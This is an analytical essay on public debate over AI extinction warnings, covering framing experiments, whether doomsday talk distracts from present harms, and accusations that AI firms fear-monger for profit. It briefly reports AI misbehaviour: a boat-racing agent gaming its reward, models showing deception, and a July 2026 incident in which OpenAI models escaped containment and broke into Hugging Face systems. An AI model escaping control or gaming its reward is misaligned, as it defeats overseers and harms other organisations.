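An experiment from May 2024 comes closer. About 3,000 American adults read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of just over 400 words, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", predicting more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work and lessons tailored to each student. Others read an article of similar length on the same subjects that predicted harm, such as that students might no longer learn to write. The table shows how each group's answers, on scales from 1 to 7, differed from those of people who read only the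 definition.

| Opinion | After the favourable article | After the unfavourable article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| The federal government should regulate AI | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Science solves problems rather than creating new ones | No clear effect | −0.22 |
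| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No clear effect | +0.31 |

The unfavourable article changed opinions at least twice as much as the favourable one. It also slightly reduced people's confidence in science as a whole, which those who warn about AI on scientific grounds might regret.

Shorter texts have had much less effect. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021), 55 percent of people supported developing AI after reading one sentence about its dangers, which included the end of humanity. Support was 59 percent after a sentence about its benefits and 58 percent after neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference. The mock articles may have had more effect because they made several arguments, but their design does not show which argument mattered.

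The measured effects of the mock articles may also be too large. The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read. This may be why that group had 1,330 people and the other two had 829 and 877. The groups could then have differed in patience as well as in what they had read. Each person also saw only one side, and Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing has little effect when people see competing frames.

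### The claim that doomsday talk is a distraction

The unfavourable article dealt with schools, jobs and surveillance. Whether talk of extinction makes people care less about such things is a separate question, which critics of the warnings often treat as settled. In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the scientific journal Nature published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. The editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The AI critic Meredith Whittaker called the warnings a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve.

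The argument that doomsday talk distracts from present harms can be made without insults. Four AI researchers pointed out in Noema magazine in July 2023 that attention is limited and that people take cues from each other about what deserves it. Extinction is a more gripping subject than a biased algorithm for approving loans. If it dominates public discussion, legislators will hold hearings on it, foundations will pay for research on it and journalists will ask about it. People whom AI already harms, who tend to have less influence to begin with, will find it harder to get help. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that calling hypothetical harms more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

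Academic writers have extended the argument from individual harms to the distribution of power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff for the view that stories of an imminent machine takeover distract the public and regulators from the economic and computing power that a few companies are accumulating. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* objects to treating extinction as the most important risk because that ranking reflects the fears of wealthy people in rich countries. The article notes that disinformation had already done damage in places like Kenya before modern chatbots existed. It also reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords thought fears of extinction were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but would not rule out a catastrophe.

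The distraction claim returned to the press in September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined calls to slow AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Lennard wrote that, whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". This version of the claim does not depend on the warnings being a sales pitch, since a sincere warning could take up just as much attention.

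*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps between the steps of the argument that talk of extinction distracts people by increasing hype and investment. The argument needs evidence that the talk caused the investment, and that the investment reduced the effort to address present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led to both the investment and the worry about extinction. The news data give this some support, since coverage in Ryazanov and colleagues' collection jumped around the launch of ChatGPT, months before the best-known warnings of 2023.

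Despite the gaps in this argument, talk of extinction could crowd out other concerns. An experiment can test whether it does so for individual readers.

### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran that test three times in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited online, none of whom took part twice. The February study had 3,000 American participants, the May study had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June study had 4,800 Americans.

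Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about threats to human existence from AI, another about immediate problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in political slant or writing style would not affect the answers.

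Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The published analysis focuses on how capable AI is of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large, adjusted for the number of tests the researchers ran. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

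| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
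| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. Nine of the ten changes in the table are increases, though most of those for immediate harm could easily be due to chance. Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

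The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which fits what the distraction claim predicts but narrowly missed statistical significance. It may have been due to chance, since the larger third study found a small increase instead. But the third study included no Britons, so it cannot rule out that British readers react differently. The drop might also have come from contrast, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity may call the loss of some jobs less significant without caring less about it.

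The third study is large enough to rule out a large fall in concern about immediate harm. Its figures imply a margin of error of between a quarter and a third of a point on the ten-point scales, so the ratings of immediate harm could have fallen by up to about 0.2 points, but not by much more.

Hoes announced the result on social media, writing that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the finding, called the phrase "beyond obnoxious". The post added that if the phrase revealed a bias, it was against the people the result helped. Hoes was more measured in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

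### Attention outside the survey

People who call doomsday talk a distraction mean that it leads others to overlook present harms. Participants in these experiments could not overlook those harms, because the researchers asked about them directly. Someone might rate biased hiring software as very harmful when asked about it in a questionnaire, but otherwise never think of it.

The headlines about extinction also did not replace any other stories. A newspaper editor who puts a warning about extinction on the front page may hold back an investigation into facial recognition, so readers never learn what the investigation found. To reproduce this, researchers could show everyone the same number of stories, replace some stories on present harms with stories about extinction, and later ask an open-ended question about which problems with AI the government should tackle.

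Another gap is the effect of long exposure. Participants answered right after seeing five headlines, but the public has been reading such warnings for years. Repetition might numb people to all warnings about AI, or it might lead them to see AI as dangerous in general and so take its present harms more seriously.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the claim that doomsday talk distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. This could happen even if legislators still care about discrimination, because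 they could run out of time before they reach it.

Warnings of extinction from AI first drew wide attention in 2023, and what followed offers some evidence about whether such warnings distract institutions from present harms. In October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Buolamwini, who feared a shift of attention, still called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. President Trump later rescinded the order, removing its protections against both kinds of harm.

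Funding did not obviously shrink either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may date from before the warnings.

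One analysis of Google searches since January 2022 estimated that when interest in existential risk rose, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League also rose, while interest in copyright fell. For most other topics, the estimated relationship was close to zero. The method accounts for general interest in AI as a possible cause of both kinds of search, but assumes they had no other common cause. The analysis acknowledges that this assumption is probably wrong and that the evidence is weak.

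None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Perhaps Congress would have passed one of those bills, or the foundations would have given more.

The strongest evidence that doomsday talk distracts governments from present harms is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Of its four round tables on risk, three covered subjects related to extinction and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said beforehand that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought that national governments and existing international talks could handle them best. Whether that division of labour is sensible or a distraction depends on whether those governments and talks address these problems.

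## "Fear-mongering": the charge that AI companies warn for profit

Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people whose companies sell it. Critics on the right accuse these companies of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt competitors, while critics on the left accuse them of advertising. Both accusations are motive attacks, which dispute a claim by pointing to what the speaker stands to gain. Such attacks can be effective. In the experiment by Barnes and colleagues, a scientist's conflict of interest reduced belief in a claim about as much as a serious flaw in the study did.

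### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk from a conference in Berkeley. In it, Clark remembers seeing frightening shapes in a dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding only a pile of clothes on a chair. When people turn on the light to look at AI, Clark writes, they find "true creatures". The image fits the package that Gamson and Modigliani called "runaway", in which people release a force they cannot control.

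Clark gives several reasons for being "deeply afraid". In 2016, Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI, where researchers were training a program to play a boat-racing video game. The program kept steering its boat back to hit the same high-scoring barrel, setting the boat on fire each time, instead of finishing the race. Clark thinks a language model can go wrong in the same way, because the reward it learns from only roughly matches what its makers want. AI systems have also begun writing some of the code for their successors. Anthropic's latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of acting as though it knew it was a tool.

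The essay proposes little that would restrict anyone. Clark wants AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and the public to force companies to share data on jobs, users' mental health and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. But a suspicious reader could find support for the charge of fear-mongering in it. Clark calls Sonnet 4.5 "excellent at coding" just before describing its unsettling behaviour, and remarks that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Clark also attacks opponents' motives, writing that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is only a tool.

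The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

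Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they ought to restrain. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, explains Sacks’s view that Anthropic would frighten the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that these rules would then eliminate competition from startups and open-source models.

### The replies from Anthropic

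Clark replied on X that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and the importance of a federal standard, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Clark also told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

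Amodei replied at greater length a week later, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). It makes three points that bear on the charge:

- Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.
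- Startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.
- Anthropic refuses to sell its AI services to companies under Chinese government control, which costs it significant revenue.

The exemption is the best of these replies. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the law it had backed applied to it and spared small competitors. The point about customers is weaker, because Sacks's theory concerns rivals. Anthropic could sensibly want more startups that build products on its models and fewer that train their own. The lost Chinese revenue shows that the company will sometimes give up money for a policy it favours, but it is not evidence of why the company warns about AI.

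None of these replies defended the fear. Clark's essay had offered reasons for it that Sacks could have disputed, such as the burning boat. Within a week the two sides were arguing about startups, state laws and Anthropic's loyalty to the administration.

They returned to the subject in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, which had fed opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the warnings were not the main cause, and that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks then called the idea of a regulatory agency "a DMV for AI". The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, issues driving licences in America and is known for long queues, and Sacks predicted similar queues of AI models awaiting approval.

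Kahn pointed out that most people nevertheless support licensing drivers. San Francisco restaurants also have to follow many rules, which are probably easier for large chains than for small owners, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. A rule can therefore favour big companies somewhat and still be worth having.

### Three claims in one word

To call someone a fearmonger is to make three claims that each need separate evidence: that the fear is false or exaggerated, that the speaker knows this, and that the speaker gains from spreading it.

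Whether the fear is false depends on facts about AI, not on Anthropic's revenue. Sacks's post contained no such facts, but *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes the view behind it. On this view, AI was improving gradually in a competitive market, and predictions that it would destroy humanity or replace most workers had turned out wrong. Later events can count for or against these claims. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped from the research environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as Kahn reports. One such incident cannot show that AI will cause a catastrophe, but it is relevant to whether the fear is justified.

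An accuser who claims that company leaders know the fear is false would need evidence that they talk differently in private, such as messages in which they laugh at the danger. Sacks offered no such evidence, and what is known of Amodei's past suggests that his concern is sincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a long discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he spoke on a podcast about the fear that companies would race to build AI and neglect safety. Albergotti, an editor with long experience of "weighing corporate BS", also concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

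These old statements make it very unlikely that Anthropic's leaders invented the fear as a business strategy. They are less useful for judging how carefully a chief executive weighs the evidence today, because people can be slow to question a sincere belief that suits them.

Testing the third claim, that the speaker gains, requires a comparison with what would have happened if Anthropic had kept quiet. Gizmodo reported that the company spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple the previous quarter's total. The spending shows that Anthropic wanted to influence the law, but not that frightening people helped it do so. Anthropic had also opposed a similar California bill the year before, and both OpenAI and Meta spoke favorably of the new law, so it is hard to hold Anthropic mainly responsible for state regulation.

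The warnings may also have harmed Anthropic. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei went to Washington in December 2025 to repair strained relations with the White House. If Baker was right that warnings make the public hostile to AI companies, that hostility hurts Anthropic too. Anthropic could still gain an advantage if its rivals suffered more, but Sacks would have to show that they do.

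A company can gain from a fear that is entirely justified. Timothy Noah, a columnist at The New Republic, argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. People who believe in the danger have the most reason to worry about regulatory capture, since rules that protect companies may leave the danger in place. In a discussion below the online post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that supporters of regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe had given this possibility little thought. By September 2026, even Sacks was objecting less to the companies' caution than to what they wanted in exchange for it. He told both to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

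### Extinction as advertising

Critics on the left usually think the warnings are aimed at investors and customers. Brian Merchant made this argument about OpenAI in a 2023 Los Angeles Times column that Techdirt quotes. He wrote that a company selling "fearsome power" doesn't need to worry about scaring off customers.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had already called something similar "criti-hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, quotes the definition "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". An example from before the AI boom is the alarm over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data. People who blamed it for Brexit and for Donald Trump's election in 2016 were attacking Facebook, but also crediting advertising on Facebook with the power to decide elections. These critics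 were not working for Facebook and may have been sincere. Criti-hype is a milder charge than fear-mongering because it concerns the effect of a criticism rather than the critic's honesty.

Seymour applies the term to AI companies' own employees, but does not doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who supported Coxon's warning, were speaking in good faith. Coxon had written that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, similarly argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it. Serazio suggests that saying AI could wipe out civilization also implies that it can handle office tasks such as answering email.

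Other versions of the argument make stronger claims. Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) attributes a profit motive to the companies in the rest of its title, "So It Can Fill Its Pockets". Atal Ahmadzai's *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026) combines the left's suspicion of corporations with Sacks's theory of capture, and says that corporations are "orchestrating a panic" to invite regulations that protect the powerful. Unlike Serazio's argument, Ahmadzai's needs evidence of intent, because "orchestrating" implies a plan.

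Serazio needs evidence that the warnings sell AI, and there is little. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025, so the warnings have not ruined its business. But strong demand for its coding tools explains part of that growth, and the company might have grown just as fast without the warnings. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and "entrepreneurial empowerment". If fear of extinction attracted customers, some advertisers would probably use it.

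The experiments on public opinion don't support the sales-pitch argument either. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read a sentence mentioning the end of humanity were no more likely than others to support developing AI. Investors may react differently, because they care more about how powerful a product will become than about whether they want to live with it. A researcher could test this by giving professional investors two versions of a company's prospectus, one with a warning about extinction and one without, and asking how much they would invest.

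Warnings could also benefit a company by justifying its existence. Seymour describes the reasoning this way: conscientious people must build dangerous AI before less scrupulous people do. Albergotti reports that Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, believes Anthropic's employees are sincere but complains that their example makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. Shapira fears an AI catastrophe and Seymour calls the idea a fantasy, but they agree that the companies gain a justification for building AI.

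Seymour also argues that the danger is unreal. In Seymour's view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and people who fear it mistake a convenient way of describing its behaviour for a cause of that behaviour. This argument is about AI, so readers can assess it without knowing what anyone earns. One possible answer is that Clark's boat kept hitting the barrel whether or not it "wanted" anything, and Clark says the case for fear does not depend on whether AI systems are self-aware. Seymour could reply that a boat stuck in a loop is very different from a machine that hides its plans and seizes laboratories.

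Some critics of the AI industry dislike the theory that its warnings are advertising. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, write that calling things hype "falls woefully short" as a way of understanding what AI is doing to society. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* criticizes the companies from the left while taking their warnings literally. It accepts that AI risks catastrophic harm and asks why private companies should have such power over the future.

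### How much a motive should count

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how far a motive can affect the value of a warning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some technology is dangerous, and then hears its manufacturer say that it is. How much the reader should change their mind depends on how much more likely the manufacturer was to give the warning if the danger is real than if it is not.

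Imagine 100 such technologies, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are harmless. If manufacturers warn about 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 40 percent of the harmless ones, the reader will hear 8 true warnings and 36 false ones. Any one warning therefore has about an 18 percent chance (8 out of 44) of being true. The table repeats the calculation for manufacturers with different motives.

| Invented case | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Ratio | Belief after the warning |
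|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning pays equally well either way | 70% | 70% | 1 | 10% |
| Warning pays, but facts matter too | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| Warning costs the speaker something | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. A chance of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 6 makes them 6 to 9, which is 6 chances in 15, or 40 percent.

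In the first row, the manufacturer would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, so the reader learns nothing from it and their belief in the danger stays at 10 percent. A motive can make a warning worthless, but the warning is evidence of safety only if manufacturers are more likely to warn when there is no danger. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AI must be safe because Anthropic profits from saying otherwise.

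Official statements from AI companies probably belong near the first two rows, since the companies have something to gain and something to lose. Statements from employees who resign are closer to the third. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Such a sacrifice is strong evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of danger, because a sincere person can be wrong. If Kokotajlo would have believed the same thing whatever the facts about AI, the ratio would again be 1.

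The number of independent people giving the warning also matters. Two independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 4, which raises belief from 10 percent to about 31 percent. If the second speaker is only repeating the first, belief stays at about 18 percent, the level after one warning. Warnings from ten executives who work together and hold stock in the same company are therefore much weaker evidence than warnings from ten people who have never met.

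The opinions of people outside the companies answer the charge of profit-seeking better than the companies' own assurances. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Academics do benefit if people think their field is important, but they do not gain from rules that hurt Anthropic's competitors.

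Alexander goes too far in calling all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". The survey and Amodei's early statements are good evidence against the story that companies made up the danger. But a company with sincere leaders could still lobby for rules that suit it, and its warnings could also impress investors.

It is fair to discount a warning because of the speaker's motive when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. Anthropic tests its own models and writes the reports on them, so an outsider who cannot repeat the tests has good reason to ask what the company wants people to believe. The discount should be larger if the speaker would have given the warning whether or not it was true, and smaller if people with other interests agree. But citing the speaker's motive becomes a way to avoid the argument when the speaker has given reasons that anyone can examine. Clark's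 claim that Sonnet 4.5 seemed more aware of itself rested on Anthropic's own report, so Sacks could fairly have asked for an outside test. But no one needs to trust Clark to evaluate the claim that a program can earn a high score by doing something its makers did not want.

### People who gain from dismissing the risk

Sacks also had investments to protect. He and Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, said they had sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings. But in July 2025 Craft took part in a $22 million investment in Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron's announcement mentioned that a White House adviser had co-founded Craft. Gizmodo concluded that Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture should "ring entirely hollow".

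That conclusion repeats the error in the attack on Anthropic. Sacks's interests are a reason not to take his word that AI is safe or that regulation is ruining startups, but they don't make the charge of capture false. Anyone can check that charge by reading SB 53 to see which companies it covers, and the law's $500 million threshold is a better answer to Sacks than the investment in Vultron.

The same calculation applies to reassurance. If a reader again starts with an invented 10 percent belief that the danger is real, a dismissal that is twice as likely if the danger is unreal lowers that belief to about 5 percent. A dismissal from someone who would dismiss the danger in any case leaves it at 10. A researcher who makes a living studying the danger and then says it is exaggerated deserves more attention, because they may lose their job for saying so. If their statement is six times as likely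 when the danger is unreal, the reader's belief falls from 10 percent to about 2.

Alexander notes in passing that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried about extinction. LeCun was already mocking "AI doomism" in 2023, before he had the company, so the company can't be the origin of his view. Alexander defends Amodei the same way, and the defence has the same limit. In 2023 LeCun worked for Meta, which also had money at stake in AI, and an old belief may be harder to give up once a company depends on it.

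Organizations that warn about AI without selling it also have interests. They depend on donors, who may give more when frightened, and one of Weiss-Blatt's criteria for a doomer was asking frightened people for money. On the other side, Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million by October 2025 into new political groups to promote AI before the 2026 elections, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Gizmodo. This partly supports Clark's remark that people are spending heavily to reassure the public. Voters who saw many of these groups' advertisements should not have counted each one as a separate opinion, and the same applies to Anthropic executives who repeat a warning.

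## Critics of AI worry: how their own tone and the names given to them affect their reception

David Sacks and Yann LeCun both reject the warnings about AI, but people who reject them often have little else in common. Some want AI companies to move faster, while others want to restrain them. Four kinds of critic have been prominent since 2023.

| Kind of critic | Main claim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
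| Accelerationist | AI will do so much good that slowing it down would cost lives | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist |
| Normal technology | AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and people can stay in control of it | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists |
| Present harms first | AI is already hurting people, which matters more than speculation about future machines | Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender |
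| Technopanic | The warnings repeat an old pattern of exaggerated fear about new technology, which leads to bad laws | Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Adam Thierer |

The different kinds of critics share some views. Andreessen also calls the warnings a panic, and Narayanan and Kapoor also think inequality and surveillance deserve more attention than extinction. But the critics do not form a single camp. Andreessen uses "doomer" for people who worry about hate speech or job losses as well as extinction, so the label would also apply to two other critics, Gebru and Bender.

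### Andreessen's essays of 2023

In June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the venture capital firm a16z published *Why AI Will Save the World* by its co-founder, Marc Andreessen. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

The essay rejects the danger of extinction for two reasons. First, it argues that AI has no goals. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Second, it calls the warnings unscientific because the people who make them do not say what evidence would prove the warnings wrong.

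Early in the essay, Andreessen writes that it is not enough to question people's motives, but he later makes an exception because he finds the warnings so extreme. He suggests that researchers who warn about the AI they are building want credit for its importance, and that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". He describes the movement as an apocalyptic cult, after mentioning the Manson Family among California's other cults. These accusations take up more than twice as many words as the two arguments.

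Some replies focused on the accusations. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, complained that Andreessen's essay was "riddled with ad hominem arguments" and asked for a real counterargument. It quoted the passage about AI not being alive as the only thing he had said about the issue itself. It overlooked his demand for a testable hypothesis, the better of his two arguments, perhaps because the insults distracted from it.

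Other replies dealt with the first argument. Dawson, in *Argument analysis of Andreessen's 'AI Will Save the World' article*, objected that a system with no will of its own can still act against people's interests, and that whether it is alive has no direct bearing on this. Clark's boat, which kept hitting the same barrel, is a harmless example. A reader commenting on a different rebuttal argued that training a language model gives it something like a goal. The same reader excused a personal attack on Andreessen in almost the same way that Andreessen had excused his own. The reader professed to dislike such attacks but made an exception for Andreessen because his essay looked like promotion for his investments.

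That October, Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that its enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but the bad ideas included existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. The headline on the news site 404 Media quoted his most inflammatory phrase, which called holding back AI "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) had similarly opened its report on the June essay with his claim that "thought police" want to suppress AI. Neither phrase conveys much of his arguments about productivity and wages.

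Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) recalled that many responses to Marc Andreessen's manifesto amounted to calling him a stupid, out-of-touch rich man. Its writer, who tends to agree with 60 to 70 percent of what Andreessen says, found most of the discussion worthless. The manifesto's tone did not bother admirers. *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, published by Faster, Please!, said its writer had yet to find a word in the manifesto to disagree with. Meyer (2023), a Fortune columnist, shared Andreessen's hopes for abundance but wanted a "less fundamentalist" route to it.

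Two of the replies addressed the manifesto's reasoning. Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, pointed out that the manifesto praised empirical testing but cited no empirical studies. A writer at the newsletter Slow Boring accepted that technological progress has made people much better off overall, but denied that every new technology must therefore be good. The writer had abandoned earlier drafts about this mistake for fear of attacking a view that nobody held, before Andreessen published a manifesto expressing it. Andreessen's bluntness made him easier to answer than a more guarded writer might have been.

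### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology* by Narayanan and Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not mean AI will matter little. They distinguish between better AI methods, useful products built with them, and widespread use of those products. Each stage takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Factories needed decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it.

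Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss the boat-racing program that appeared in Clark's essay six months later. They accept that it pursued the wrong aim, but expect systems built that way to be more useless than dangerous in the real world. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. An AI system might instead behave well until it had gained power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat this as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

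The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly supports both sides. The behaviour came to light during testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the test did not stop it from reaching another company's systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is much calmer than Andreessen's. They admit uncertainty and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, whereas Andreessen demanded testable claims from the other side without offering a comparable test of his own view. Some of their language is still sharp. They call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and some of the assumptions behind the fear "dubious", but those words describe ideas rather than people.

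The best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor came from the AI Futures Project, the research group they most disagreed with. In the same month as their essay, the group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans at almost everything within a few years. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, after which the limits observed today will no longer apply. It mentions three debates between members of the two teams and thanks Narayanan and Kapoor for the effort they put into them. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* called the reply "grumpy", although its subject was AI.

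In November 2025 the two sides wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They still disagreed about how much AI would change the world within a decade. But they agreed that nobody had worked out how to make AI reliably do what people intend, and that independent auditors should examine AI developers.

Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument on the grounds that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. The journalist Derek Thompson evidently thought their tone worth mentioning, writing that they had "calmly pointed out" how often new technologies produce bubbles, monopolies and a period of poor safety.

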